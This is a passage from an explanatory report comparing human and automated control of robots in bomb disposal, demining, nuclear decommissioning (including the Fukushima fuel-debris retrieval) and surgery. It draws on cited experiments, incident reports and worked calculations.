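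The approval step probably explains some of this. Under teleoperation, the arm moves with the operator's hand, so a slip may already have caused a collision by the time it appears on the screen. An animation lets the operator catch the error before the arm moves. But operators who placed the virtual hands themselves also saw an animation, and they still had more collisions than those who received proposals. The software was evidently better than the operators at working out where the hands should go.

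However, it had a large advantage because the researchers had taught it these tasks beforehand. The learning method can learn a task from one human demonstration and adapt the motions when the objects have moved, but in this experiment the objects stayed in the same positions for every trial of a task. A technician facing an unfamiliar device has no such model. The result is good evidence for automating familiar jobs around the device, such as opening a cabinet or fetching a tool, but much weaker evidence for automating contact with the device itself. The preview can also be wrong. If the sensors place an object two centimetres too far left, the animation will show a successful grasp in the wrong place, and only the camera picture can reveal the mistake.

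### Did assistance even out expertise?

Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues call the proposals a "performance equalizer". When operators placed the virtual hands themselves, the bomb disposal group took significantly longer than the contest group. With the proposals, the difference was no longer significant.

The proposals removed a gap between the groups that appeared only with the screen interface. The contest group already had experience with that interface, while the bomb disposal group was used to switches, joysticks and camera pictures. With the replica arms, the groups' times did not differ significantly. The result therefore does not show that software can replace a technician's experience. With six people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference.

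The bomb disposal group also had mixed preferences. Their overall ranking showed no significant difference between the proposals and the replica arms with the three-dimensional view, even though that view slowed the work without measurably improving its accuracy. Operators found the view informative but awkward to adjust while their hands were busy with the replica arms.

Operators got faster when they repeated a task with the same method, but not when they repeated it with a different one. This is a concern for any squad that plans to use teleoperation as a fallback. A technician who spends most days approving proposals may not get better at steering the arm, but will have to steer it when there are no proposals for an unfamiliar device.

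### What squads are buying now

Recently ordered robots mostly improve what the operator can see and feel. In January 2026 the US Navy and Marine Corps ordered 34 T7 robots from L3Harris (Fletcher, 2026, *US Navy, Marines to get L3Harris robots for bomb disposal missions*). The T7 climbs stairs, has several cameras and can lift nearly 300 pounds. Its controls vibrate to give the operator a sense of touch. The US Air Force bought 170 T7s in 2021.

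DE&S's *First batch of high-tech robots delivered to UK forces* reports that Britain has ordered 50 of the smaller T4, which also has touch feedback. The UK government's *New bomb disposal robots for the British Army* gives the order's value as £21 million, which is £420,000 per robot if the whole sum went on robots. At that price, a squad might hesitate to treat a robot as expendable. Carpenter raises a related worry, that technicians who become attached to their robots may make different decisions as a result. Either kind of reluctance would defeat the robot's purpose if it led an operator to protect the robot at the expense of people nearby.

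Roger, a humanoid robot from the American company Minerva Humanoids, uses shared control. The operator wears a virtual reality headset, sees through the robot's cameras and controls its hands for fine work, while software handles balance, navigation and recovery from falls (Dina, 2026, *Minerva Humanoids raises $10M for humanoids that do dangerous jobs*). Minerva planned its first paid pilots for autumn 2026.

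Roger's advantage is its second hand. Most remotely controlled robots for bomb technicians have only one arm, according to InternetUA's *Новий робот дозволяє саперам знешкоджувати вибухівку дистанційно* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, so harder jobs still require a technician to put on a protective suit and walk to the device. But a tracked robot can stand still while touching a device, whereas a humanoid like Roger has to keep balancing. If Roger loses its footing with its hands on a device, the software must either move the hands or let the robot fall.

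A squad might weigh this as in the following example, which uses invented numbers. Suppose that in 1,000 call-outs a one-armed robot leaves 100 jobs for a technician to finish in person, and that a humanoid could do half of those but falls on the device once in every 200 call-outs it attends. Sending the humanoid only to the 100 jobs the one-armed robot can't finish would save technicians 50 trips to the device, as many as sending it to every call-out would, and would reduce the expected number of falls from five to 0.5.

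Minerva also says that operators learn to control the robot's whole body in minutes. That may be true for walking it around a room. *Breaking Down the Barriers* (2024), which surveyed more than 70 people in Britain and Japan, reports that non-experts found teleoperation frustrating and physically stressful with all three robots in the study. Earlier experience with virtual reality made no significant difference to their performance. None of them used a headset to control the robot, though, so the study doesn't directly test Minerva's claim.

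There appear to be no public data from real call-outs on how often bomb disposal robots make errors under teleoperation, shared control and supervised control. Orders show what squads want, demonstrations show what a robot can do in favourable conditions, and the MIT experiment used cylinders and a cabinet. Squads have reason to keep their failures secret, since a bomb-maker could learn from them, but they could pool the figures privately. British teams attend thousands of call-outs a year. If a good share of these involve robots and each team logs the control mode and every unintended contact, they could gather enough cases for a useful comparison fairly soon.

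### Searching a field for mines

A bomb call-out usually starts with an object someone has already noticed, but a mine clearance crew first has to find a few dangerous objects in a large, nearly all harmless area. Shephard's *Uncrewed ground vehicles put to the test as NATO eyes autonomous shift* lists demining among the battlefield roles in which ground robots are gaining importance. The search is the part of demining that best suits autonomous operation, because it is repetitive, a robot that strays can go back, and the crew can check its position log for skipped ground.

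Automation could save much of the labour of mine clearance. In a hypothetical field of 10,000 square metres with 20 mines, a person who sweeps one square metre a minute needs 167 hours to cover the ground. The detector flags 19 of the mines and 1,000 pieces of scrap metal, and checking these alarms at 15 minutes each takes another 255 hours. A robot that carries the detector saves the 167 hours, and software that correctly dismisses half the scrap saves a further 125. Together they remove about 70% of the labour and leave people to check the objects most likely to be mines.

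The two savings carry very different risks. A false alarm costs 15 minutes, and the deminer who checks it discovers the error. A missed mine stays in the ground, and nobody looks there again unless the crew makes a second sweep, preferably with a different kind of sensor that won't miss the same mine for the same reason. If *q* is the probability that a signal comes from a mine, *C* the cost of checking it and *H* the harm from leaving a mine behind, the crew should check whenever

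$$q > \frac{C}{H}$$

Suppose *H* is equivalent to 50,000 hours of work, or about 28 working years. Then a 15-minute check is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mine exceeds one in 200,000. If the software dismisses 500 signals and one in 1,000 dismissed signals is a mine, it saves 125 hours of checking but causes an expected loss of 25,000 hours. So it makes sense to automate the sweep long before letting software dismiss signals.

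The same reasoning supports using a more sensitive detector, but only up to a point. Suppose a more sensitive setting finds 0.8 more mines on average but adds 4,000 false alarms, which take 1,000 hours to check. For this field alone, the extra checking is worthwhile. But if robots do the sweeping, the crew could use those 1,000 hours to clear nearly four similar fields at the normal setting and remove about 75 mines. The sensitive setting could therefore lead to more deaths than it prevents if people have to cross the uncleared fields every day to reach water or crops. If they can stay out of those fields, a mine missed in ground they believe is safe is the greater danger.

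## Nuclear cleanup: error rates under remote and automatic control

In a search for radioactive contamination, as in a search for mines, a missed spot usually does more harm than a false alarm. Nuclear workers often search for contamination in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet with a window and built-in gloves. The gloves protect workers from most of the danger, but accidents still occasionally expose people to radiation, and the work is physically exhausting. Britain's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA) therefore wants people to stop doing half of all glovebox work by hand by 2030. Teleoperated robots are the obvious replacement because the industry already uses them, but there was little evidence of how well people work with them.

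### Surveying a glovebox by hand and by robot

In *Assessing tele-manipulation systems using task performance for glovebox operations* (2022), Lopez Pulgarin, Tokatli and colleagues compared a teleoperated arm with human hands. Seven people took part, six of them trained remote-handling operators. Each person moved a radiation probe over a 30 by 40 centimetre area of the glovebox, divided into 12 squares, and reported which were contaminated. The researchers had sprayed one to four squares with a liquid that a training probe registers as radiation. The probe has to move slowly at a small, constant height, because its reading depends on the distance to the source. It must not touch the surface, because a single contact can contaminate or damage the probe.

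Each person did four surveys by hand and then four with a robotic arm that reached in through a glove port. They steered the arm with a force-feedback controller, sitting half a metre from the glovebox with a clear view inside.

| Per survey | By hand | Teleoperated arm |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 96 seconds | 199 seconds |
| Contaminated squares missed | 0 | 0.42 |
| Clean squares reported as contaminated | 0.75 | 1.82 |
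| Collisions between probe and floor | Fewer | Significantly more |

The teleoperators missed about 12 contaminated squares in 28 surveys, or about one in six if the average survey had 2.5. They also raised more false alarms, so too much or too little caution does not explain the result. An operator who reports every doubtful square has more false alarms but fewer misses. When both increase, the operator is probably getting worse information from the probe.

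If the errors were independent, a second survey would cut the misses to about one in 36, but the two surveys together would take four times as long as a single survey by hand. The real gain would be smaller, because a corner that is hard to reach on the first survey is also hard to reach on the second.

Lopez Pulgarin and colleagues report very small p-values, such as 0.00003 for the difference in time. These overstate the evidence because each person did several surveys, but the tests treat every survey as independent. If each person is counted once, the strongest possible result, with all seven doing worse with the arm, would have a p-value of about 0.016. The difference is still very likely real for this robot, but its size is less certain. The perfect record by hand covers only about 70 contaminated squares, so the true miss rate could be as high as 4%.

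The operators had an easier job than they would at many real sites, where they would have to rely on camera images. Hand work was also easier than usual, because participants wore one pair of protective gloves, while glovebox workers normally wear several layers. The participants also knew the radiation was simulated, which may have made them less careful with both methods.

This experiment shows how much accuracy and time a site may lose when a teleoperated robot replaces a person working at the glovebox. It didn't include an autonomous robot, so it can't show whether one would do better than the teleoperated robot.

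### Why the arm did worse

Most of the collisions came from poor depth perception. The operator looks through tinted glass on one side of the glovebox, which makes it hard to judge the gap between the probe and the floor. Force feedback could have made up for this, but the controller did not convey light contacts, so everyone relied on sight to detect collisions. The controller also resisted the operator's hand both when the arm met an obstacle and when the controller reached the limit of its own range of motion, and one participant said the two feel the same.

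The arm also differed in shape from the controller. It had seven joints, one more than it needed to put the probe in a given position, so its elbow could swing while the probe stayed still. Operators found these movements hard to predict. They could adjust the elbow with buttons, but five of the seven looked away from the glovebox at least once to find or check a control. In interviews, several operators asked for a controller built like the arm. They were used to such a system from their work at the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment, so familiarity may explain part of the preference.

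The probe weighed 0.9 kilograms, and the arm had to hold it out almost horizontally. When an operator engaged the controller with the probe near the floor, the probe sometimes dropped suddenly and hit it. A robot that stops safely when its operator releases a dead man's switch may therefore still cause an accident when the operator presses the switch again.

These problems are partly specific to one commercial system, so another teleoperated arm might do much better. Lopez Pulgarin and colleagues suggest software that holds the probe at a fixed height and angle while the person moves it across the surface. This form of shared control would address the main cause of the collisions while leaving the search to the operator. They also want the controller to support the probe's weight between movements. Practice alone seems less promising, since the participants did not steadily improve over their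 four surveys, though four is too few to rule out slow learning.

### Stacking blocks with and without software

*Towards Advanced Robotic Manipulations for Nuclear Decommissioning* (Marturi, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2017) compared teleoperation with supervised control. Ten people who had never used the equipment steered a robotic arm with a game controller, watching through cameras, to stack three wooden cubes. Each made three attempts while a recording of industrial noise played. An attempt failed if the arm hit something, the operator misjudged the target, or the arm failed to grip or stack a block properly. The success rate was 74%. Many participants struggled to match the different camera views with one another, which led to collisions.

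In the supervised version, a person marked a block on the screen. Software then matched the block's known shape to the picture from a camera on the arm, moved the gripper into place, grasped the block and put it on the stack. This version succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, and both failures happened when the software lost track of a block's position. It had no collisions and took 49.3 seconds on average for all three blocks, which was faster than the human operators.

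The success rates do not show that the software was more reliable. The novices' rate of 0.74 represents about 22 successes in 30 attempts and has a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 0.88, while the software's rate of 0.80 has an interval from 0.44 to 0.97. If those were the true rates, a team would need roughly 770 runs of each method to detect the difference reliably. The lack of collisions is encouraging but not conclusive, because an arm that collided in one run out of four would have a 6% chance of completing ten runs without a collision.

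The comparison was also uneven in ways that more runs would not fix. Professional operators would probably have outperformed the novices, and the software had steady lighting, blocks of known size and a fixed place to stack them. In real cleanup work, it would have to handle broken pipes and crushed drums whose shapes are not known in advance. But computer vision has improved so much since 2017 that two tracking failures in ten runs are weak evidence of what current software could do.

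The same novices also used the arm to press three buttons in order. Their success rate was 0.95 in two quiet rounds and 0.87 in two rounds with industrial noise. With 20 attempts in each condition, the difference is one or two failures. But the noisy rounds always came last, when people had already practised, so if noise harms performance, the figures probably understate the effect.

Operator error was already a prominent problem at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest inspired by the Fukushima accident. Tasks in the 2015 finals included driving a vehicle, opening a door and turning a valve. Christopher Atkeson and colleagues, who had competed, concluded in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* that improving the interaction between operators and robots was the most cost-effective way to improve the robots' performance. They held operators responsible for much of the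 teams' success and many of their failures. That is a reason to improve operators' tools before removing the operators, though robot software was far weaker in 2015 than it is now.

### Retrieving melted fuel at Fukushima

Three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant contain 880 tons of debris, according to *AI robots and drones to assist in Fukushima nuclear plant cleanup* (Ida, 2026). By October 2026, the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had removed about 0.9 grams in two rounds, roughly one billionth of the total. TEPCO made these first retrievals to get samples and develop methods for removing the rest.

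The first tool was a telescopic device that crews pushed into the No. 2 reactor's containment vessel by attaching a series of pipes behind it. TEPCO's *Causes and Countermeasures for Suspension of Unit 2 PCV Fuel Debris Trial* (2024) describes how the pipes ended up in the wrong order. On 27 July 2024, contractors carried four of the five pipes to the work area and left the first behind because they were close to their planned radiation dose for the day. In their hurry to leave, they reported that all five were in place. Because of the radiation, the contractor's manager did not go to check.

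The next day, workers threaded a cable through the four pipes. The manager then found the missing pipe, mistook it for the second one, and told the workers to put it fourth. TEPCO checked that the cable was in the pipes but not that the pipes were in the right order.

The crew noticed the mistake on 22 August, during a final on-site check. The device had already reached the isolation valve, which separates the inside of the containment vessel from the outside, and the crew stopped it before it went through. The pipes had identification numbers, but workers in full protective gear could not always read them, and operators in the remote control room could not see them at all. Training had not helped because the pipes in the mock-up were already in the right order.

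On 17 September, as the crew prepared to grasp debris, the two cameras at the tip of the device stopped sending pictures. TEPCO's *The status of Unit 2 fuel debris trial retrieval* (2024) explains how engineers narrowed down the cause. They swapped the cameras' connections inside the reactor building, and the missing pictures moved to different monitors. The link to the control room was therefore working, and the fault lay closer to the cameras. The pipe and camera problems delayed the mission by several months, according to The Independent. Before the second retrieval, workers trained to check the pipe order and handle camera problems, and the device got a new camera and a steadier tip.

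TEPCO has since moved to a robotic arm developed by the Japanese institute IRID. The arm is 22 metres long, has 18 axes and weighs 4.6 tons (IRID, 2026). It entered the vessel on 2 October 2026, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026). It will first cut away rails and cables with high-pressure water and collect images and 3D data, which is expected to take about half a year. TEPCO expects to start removing debris with the arm in 2027, probably several grams.

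TEPCO's *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2026) describes two control modes that the project uses side by side. The long arm is under supervised control. It follows movement programs that engineers tested repeatedly in full-size replicas, while an operator advances it with a mouse and checks its speed, joint angles and position. Operators teleoperate a separate two-armed manipulator that stays in the sealed enclosure outside the vessel. It changes the arm's tools and cameras and puts debris samples into containers.

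It seems sensible to automate the arm's entry and leave tool changes and jammed parts to a remote operator. The arm has to pass through an opening with only 10 to 20 millimetres of clearance, and an angle error of 0.05 degrees at one end of a 22-metre arm would move the other end by about 19 millimetres. Few people could steer that accurately by hand. The opening also has a known shape, so engineers can build a copy and rehearse. Changing a tool or freeing a jammed part varies more each time, and a person can respond to what the cameras show.

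The programs are less reliable farther in, because a replica can contain only the obstacles that engineers know about. Operators also see a virtual model of the arm's surroundings, but if a cable has moved since the last scan, the model shows free space where the cable now hangs. The plan to clear obstacles and scan the interior before taking samples therefore makes later movements safer and gives engineers data for the next machine.

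### Which failures would another mode have prevented?

The arm also had problems before it went in. By April 2026, engineers had traced a communications error to water in a connector, which they sealed and retested, according to TEPCO (2026). In July, a brake in one of the arm's joints would not release.

| Failure | Source of the problem | Would another control mode have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
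| Pipes in the wrong order | People preparing the device by hand | No |
| No pictures from two cameras | Equipment near the tip of the device | No |
| Communications error | Water in a connector | No |
| Brake that would not release | Probably a mechanical fault in one joint | No |

An autonomous telescopic device would have received its pipes from the same hurried workers. If it had relied on the two lost cameras, it would have had less information and might have continued when a person would have stopped. Direct human control would not have kept the connector dry or released the brake.

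Even a teleoperated robot could have helped by carrying the pipes, because its operator would not have been rushing to escape the radiation. But there were cheaper remedies. TEPCO added more visible markings, wrote the pipe positions into the procedure and started checking the preparatory work itself. Designers could go further and shape the pipe ends so that only the right ones fit together.

The four failures at Fukushima show that a site can choose the right control mode and still lose months to a problem with a pipe, a camera or a connector. A planner who compares only the robot's errors under each mode would leave out the work people do by hand before the robot starts. But four failures are too few to show that steering is easy or that the control mode is unimportant at Fukushima, and these four became public because they delayed the work. If an operator brushed the arm against a rail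 without damaging anything, the public might never hear of it.

### Why the robot can usually stop

Work on old nuclear material usually doesn't require a robot to move quickly. The melted fuel at Fukushima has been there since 2011, and leaving it for another afternoon normally changes little. This makes supervised control more attractive, because an operator can pause the robot before each movement and study the proposed movement for ten minutes if necessary, with delay as the main drawback.

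The Fukushima arm's design makes stopping easier. Each joint has a brake that a permanent magnet holds closed. Switching on an electromagnet cancels the magnet's pull, and a spring then releases the brake. If the power fails, the brakes hold the arm in place. The stuck brake in July was a nuisance, but a joint that won't move is less dangerous than one that can't hold its load.

A robot that has stopped safely may still be hard to get out. If the tip of the arm fails inside the vessel, the crew may have to cut it off and end the investigation. They may also have to cut the arm itself if it jams and they can't withdraw it. TEPCO therefore plans to straighten the arm whenever it must stay in the vessel, and monitors the electric current in the motors for early signs of trouble. In tests, operators could bring the arm back with all its cameras off, using the control program and the virtual model.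 The brake jammed during checks behind a closed isolation valve, but the same fault would have been far more serious a few months later, with the arm extended into the reactor.

Waiting also exposes the equipment to more radiation. Tests could not confirm the manufacturer's figures for some of the arm's cameras, so TEPCO replaced those that would receive high doses. The new ones met their specification but cannot withstand the whole planned dose, so operators will have to change them with the manipulator during the job. TEPCO has also lengthened the daily work periods to reduce the arm's total time in the vessel. Besides adding to labor costs, a slow mode could therefore require more camera changes on a long enough job, and operators could make an error during each change.

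Stopping a robot is usually safe, except in cases such as a leaking tank or a robot that has to keep its balance. Before relying on a stop button, a site should also check how the robot will start moving again.

### From remote work to planned autonomy

At Sellafield, Britain's largest nuclear cleanup site, people have long done most remote handling with mechanical arms that changed little after the 1940s. Marturi and colleagues describe a more powerful machine, a hydraulic robot whose operator stood behind a lead-glass window more than a metre thick and pressed buttons to move each joint. The operator had to work out which joints to move, and the glass made it hard to judge depth. More recent remote tools at Sellafield include a robotic arm for gloveboxes and a swabbing tool, which wipes a surface so that staff can measure the contamination it picks up. Swabbing suits a robot because the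 operator can repeat it. But if the swab presses too lightly, a contaminated surface may look clean, and the glovebox experiment suggests that an operator may not feel how hard the swab is pressing.

Automating the older machines is difficult because many have no joint sensors, so software cannot determine the arm's position. Adding sensors could compromise the robots' safety certification, and radiation damages electronics. Marturi and colleagues used a camera at a distance instead. Their software matched the known shapes of four parts of an arm to the image and calculated the joint angles from the base outwards. Typical errors ranged from 0.6 degrees at the first joint to 4.1 degrees at the last, and an error in one joint could carry over into the estimate for the next. On an arm with a two-metre reach, 0.6 degrees at the base moves the tool by about two centimetres. That may be accurate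 enough for lifting waste in an open area, but not for cutting next to a pipe that must stay intact.

The amount of work is a strong argument for automation. Sellafield must pack 69,600 cubic metres of old intermediate-level waste into 179,000 containers, and people must first open and sort many of the existing containers. If teleoperation slowed all glovebox tasks as much as it slowed the survey, moving half of them to teleoperated arms would increase total operator hours by just over 50%, and the industry's remote-handling workforce is already ageing.

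The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA) is paying up to £9.5 million over four years for Auto-SAS, a robotic system that will sort waste at the former Oldbury power station. The authority's *NDA launches pioneering robotics partnership to manage nuclear waste* says sensors will categorise each item before robotic arms pick it up and send it to the right disposal route. The developers are due to have a full system working without radioactive material by August 2027, followed by a demonstration with real waste.

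Sites currently treat all mixed waste as intermediate-level waste because sorting it by hand is dangerous. This wastes expensive storage, but it keeps intermediate-level waste out of containers meant for low-level waste. Auto-SAS could save a great deal of money by separating the two, but it could also put intermediate-level waste in the low-level containers by mistake.

A small error rate per item can become a large one per container. Suppose the system sorts 1,000 items, of which 300 are intermediate-level, and misclassifies 2% of each kind. It then puts 6 intermediate-level items among 686 low-level ones. If each drum holds 50 items, the low-level waste fills 14 drums, and as many as six of them could contain an intermediate-level item. The site could send every doubtful item to the more hazardous category, as it does now, and measure each full drum before it leaves, while someone can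 still open it and correct the mistake. With these safeguards, autonomous sorting looks like a good use of the technology, because most errors would waste storage space rather than compromise safety.

Japan's plans are broader and less definite. The Korean news report *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입* (Kim, 2026) describes a plan by the Japanese government and TEPCO to use autonomous AI robots at Fukushima. They intended to set up a consortium with companies and universities by the end of 2026, and the economy ministry planned a budget of about 400 billion yen. The candidates include drones to inspect buildings, robots to collect data, and arms to cut and remove pipes.

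It is better to automate the inspection robots first, because a drone can usually go back to a room it missed, but nobody can undo a wrong cut. Software might still guide the saw better than people do, especially where the operator has only a two-dimensional image. If so, a person could approve the position of each cut while the software controls the blade.

Neither the glovebox nor the block-stacking experiment tested that arrangement, but TEPCO could test it cheaply with uncontaminated pipes. It plans to begin large-scale debris removal in fiscal 2037, starting with the No. 3 reactor. That leaves time for thousands of practice cuts in each mode, with the same operators, lighting and tools, and with some pipes deliberately mislabelled.

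## Surgery: remote-controlled, supervised and autonomous operations compared

Operators at Fukushima can study a movement for ten minutes before allowing it, but a surgeon whose patient starts to bleed has to act at once. Most robotic surgery is still teleoperated. The da Vinci, the leading surgical robot, was used in about 3.15 million procedures in 2025, according to Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*. The best-established exceptions to teleoperation are machines that cut bone. Software has also begun to perform soft-tissue surgery, but mainly on plastic models, dead tissue and animals.

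### From the surgeon's hand to the instrument

The surgeon sits at a console, looks at a magnified three-dimensional image and moves two hand controllers. Beside the patient, robotic arms hold a camera and long, thin instruments that enter the body through small incisions. According to *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026), public recordings of gallbladder removals with Versius, a robot made by CMR Surgical, include the position and angle of both hand controllers, the state of the grips and the clutch, whether the instruments are following the hands, and the scale of the movements. Surgeons may use the clutch often. A veterinarian trying an experimental console on a pig's gallbladder released the clutch 46 times in about 28 minutes, or once every 37 seconds.

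A rigid instrument inserted through an incision can tilt in two directions, roll, and slide in and out, but it can't move sideways at the incision without dragging on the patient's body. It therefore works like a lever, and a surgeon holding it has to move the handle left to send the tip right. A robot's software makes the tip move the same way as the surgeon's hand and keeps the pivot point at the incision.

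The software also scales movements down and filters out tremor. Hands tremble several times a second, faster than surgeons usually mean to move them, so a filter can remove much of the tremor by damping rapid movements. A simple filter multiplies the size of a movement with frequency *f* by

$$G = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (2\pi f \tau)^2}}$$

where τ is the filter's time constant. With τ at 0.05 seconds, a tremor of ten cycles per second shrinks to 30% of its size, while a deliberate movement of one cycle per second keeps 95%. If the robot also scales movements down five to one, half a millimetre of tremor at the hand becomes 0.03 millimetres at the tip.

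The filter also delays slow movements by about 0.05 seconds, and stronger smoothing adds more delay. Yee and colleagues measured an extreme case in a sensor for hand-held instruments. Its depth readings lagged by about a third of a second and showed a movement of one cycle per second at only 42% of its true size.

The surgeon doesn't approve these corrections individually, but this still counts as teleoperation because the instruments should move only when the surgeon's hands do.

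### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) found 49 surgical robots in US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records from 2015 to 2023 and rated each one by its most autonomous function.

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Steadies, guides or limits the surgeon's movements | Controls every movement | 42 |
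| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out a preprogrammed task | Selects the task and supplies the settings | 4 |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Proposes plans for this patient and carries out the approved one | Chooses or revises the plan | 3 |
| 4. High-level autonomy | Selects the best plan, carries it out and makes minor changes | Approves the plan and supervises | 0 |
| 5. Full autonomy | Plans and performs the whole operation without approval | May intervene | 0 |

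Level 1 covers teleoperation and shared control, Levels 2 to 4 mostly cover supervised control, and Level 5 covers autonomous operation. The three robots at Level 3 mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles.

The FDA prefers to call all these machines "robotically-assisted surgical devices", on the grounds that the surgeon controls them directly and continuously. By Lee and colleagues' count, seven of the 49 do not fit that description.

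The same machines have different levels on other scales. *Surgery 4.0* puts automatic bone milling and laser eye surgery at Level 4 because the machine cuts while the surgeon only supervises. Levels also don't measure risk, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. A Level 3 robot that harvests hair can do far less damage than a Level 1 robot operating next to the heart.

Clearance also does not mean that a robot has been shown to work in patients. Manufacturers took 44 of the 49 robots through a route called 510(k), which requires them to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Small changes over successive clearances could therefore add up to a very different robot. Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical test data, though these included all three at Level 3.

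The FDA's 2025 clearances extended automation mostly in bone surgery. In March it cleared mBôs, a knee-replacement robot. Zimmer Biomet (2025), which acquired the robot's developer, Monogram, describes it as semi-autonomous. It would probably be at Level 2 or 3 on Lee and colleagues' scale, depending on whether the surgeon or the software produces the plan. The FDA also cleared Dynamis, a spine robot with two arms for guiding the surgeon and one for navigation (Becker's Spine Review, *6 spine, orthopedic robots in the headlines*). In November it cleared a new version of the ROSA Knee robot that mainly adds more personalised planning (Zimmer Biomet, 2025).

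In September 2026 Intuitive, which makes the da Vinci surgical robot, announced European clearance for force feedback on its newest model. Force feedback gives the surgeon more information, but the surgeon still controls the robot. Nordqvist (2026) reported in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* that surgeons still controlled operations in hospitals.

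### What goes wrong under teleoperation

The largest body of evidence on failures comes from an FDA database of incidents involving medical devices. For *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues used software to extract reports about robots for minimally invasive surgery from 2000 to 2013 and checked the results by hand. They found 10,624 reports, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. US surgeons carried out about 1.75 million robotic procedures in that period, so there was roughly one report per 160 procedures.

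| Malfunction | Reports | Injuries | Deaths | Surgeons switched to another technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 | 2.4% |
| Damaged tip covers or electrical arcing | 1,111 | 193 | 0 | 1.6% |
| Unintended operation of instruments | 1,078 | 52 | 2 | 8.6% |
| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 | 61.6% |
| Lost or blurred video | 275 | 18 | 0 | 52.7% |

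(One report can appear in several rows. The study's abstract gives unintended operation as 8.6% of all reports, but 1,078 out of 10,624 is 10.1%.)

Broken and sparking instruments injured the most patients. An autonomous robot with the same instruments would presumably have many of the same accidents, just as the pipe and camera failures at Fukushima would have happened under any control mode. Unintended operation is more troubling for teleoperation because it includes movements that the surgeon didn't command or couldn't stop. The category also includes instruments that didn't work, so there were fewer than 1,078 such movements.

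System errors and video problems rarely injured anyone but often ended the robotic part of the operation. Restarting the software can take minutes. In the pig experiment with the experimental console, a fault interrupted the robotic work for 3.7 minutes. If a restart doesn't help, someone in the room has to finish with hand-held instruments or through a larger incision. Hospitals therefore need surgeons who can operate without the robot, and would need them even more if software did the routine work.

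These reports can't show how often robotic surgery goes wrong. Manufacturers, distributors and hospitals have to report incidents, while doctors and patients may choose to. Manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of the reports, and only 2% were voluntary. The database therefore mostly contains problems that a company heard about and considered reportable. Hospitals that published their own figures found malfunctions in about 3% of procedures on average, more than six times the rate in the database.

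The bias also affects the apparent causes. In a sample of 410 injury reports, 62% involved device malfunctions and only 7% involved mistakes by the surgical team. Surgeons may make more mistakes than this suggests, because people are less likely to report a surgeon's mistake to a database about devices. The reports on 86 deaths attributed half of them to the inherent risks of surgery, and nearly a third of the reports gave no cause.

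Trends are just as hard to interpret. The yearly number of reports rose about 32-fold after 2006, while procedures rose tenfold, but the manufacturer changed its reporting practices in 2012 and press coverage increased in 2013. Reported injuries and deaths stayed fairly steady from 2007, at about 83 per 100,000 procedures. Reported deaths were nine times as common in heart, chest, head and neck surgery as in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. Much of that gap could come from harder operations, sicker patients and less practice with the robot.

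Newer reports also describe equipment problems. Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, found 546 events in hip replacements from 2017 to 2021, 304 of which were hardware failures during the operation. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* found that gynaecology reports from 2010 to 2020 mostly attributed problems to accessories rather than the robot itself. Giffen, Ezzone and Ekwenna (2021), in *Robotic stapler use*, linked 31 complications of at least moderate severity to robotic staplers since 2014, but couldn't calculate a rate because nobody knew how often surgeons used the staplers.

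### A knee replacement, step by step

Robots that cut bone automatically have been treating patients for years. A typical knee replacement might go like this:

1. A CT scan records the shape of the patient's bones. Software proposes where the implant should sit and which bone to remove, and the surgeon revises or approves the plan.
2. The surgeon opens the knee and fixes the leg in place, or attaches markers that let the robot track it.
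3. The surgeon touches several points on the bone with a probe, and software matches them to the scan.
4. The robot removes the planned bone while the surgeon watches, ready to stop it.
5. The surgeon checks the cut, fits the implant and closes the wound.

In the third step, which engineers call registration, the software has to find a rotation *R* and a shift *d* that turn any point in the scan into a point in the operating room:

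$$p_{\text{room}} = R\,p_{\text{scan}} + d$$

Aligning the surgical plan with the bone takes only six numbers, three for the rotation and three for the shift. Three well-spaced points are enough to calculate them, and further points can reveal a mistake. If the leg moves, the software updates the six numbers and the whole plan moves with the bone. Cutting one part of the bone doesn't change the shape of the rest. Registration can still be wrong, and a rotation error of one degree misplaces a cut 50 millimetres from the centre of rotation by about 0.9 millimetres. But the surgeon can check it before the robot starts, by touching a landmark with the probe and seeing whether the screen shows the probe in the right place.

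Soft tissue needs an extra term:

$$p_{\text{room}} = R\,p_{\text{scan}} + d + u(p_{\text{scan}}, \text{time})$$

Here *u* is the extra distance that each point has moved because the tissue has stretched, folded or swollen. It can differ at every point and change from one second to the next. *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy* lists reasons including breathing, the bowel's own contractions, variations in anatomy, and organs that look alike. The instruments also change *u* by pulling on the tissue, and bleeding can hide the surface that the cameras need to see to measure *u*. The robot therefore can't rely on a scan from the day before to determine where to cut.

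Stopping is also safer when the robot is working on bone. If a milling robot halts halfway through, the surgeon can usually take a moment to find out why, whereas a patient will keep bleeding if a robot halts just after cutting an artery.

Soft tissue doesn't by itself rule out automation, however. AquaBeam, which Lee and colleagues put at Level 2, removes prostate tissue with a robotically controlled waterjet after the surgeon has mapped the treatment using live images. The laser in eye surgery also follows a programmed sequence once the surgeon has docked the eye. In both cases the surgeon plans the work with the tissue already in position for treatment, and the machine makes only one kind of cut. In knee surgery, a saw that follows the bone plan perfectly can still injure ligaments, or the important vessels and nerves behind the knee, if they are in its path.

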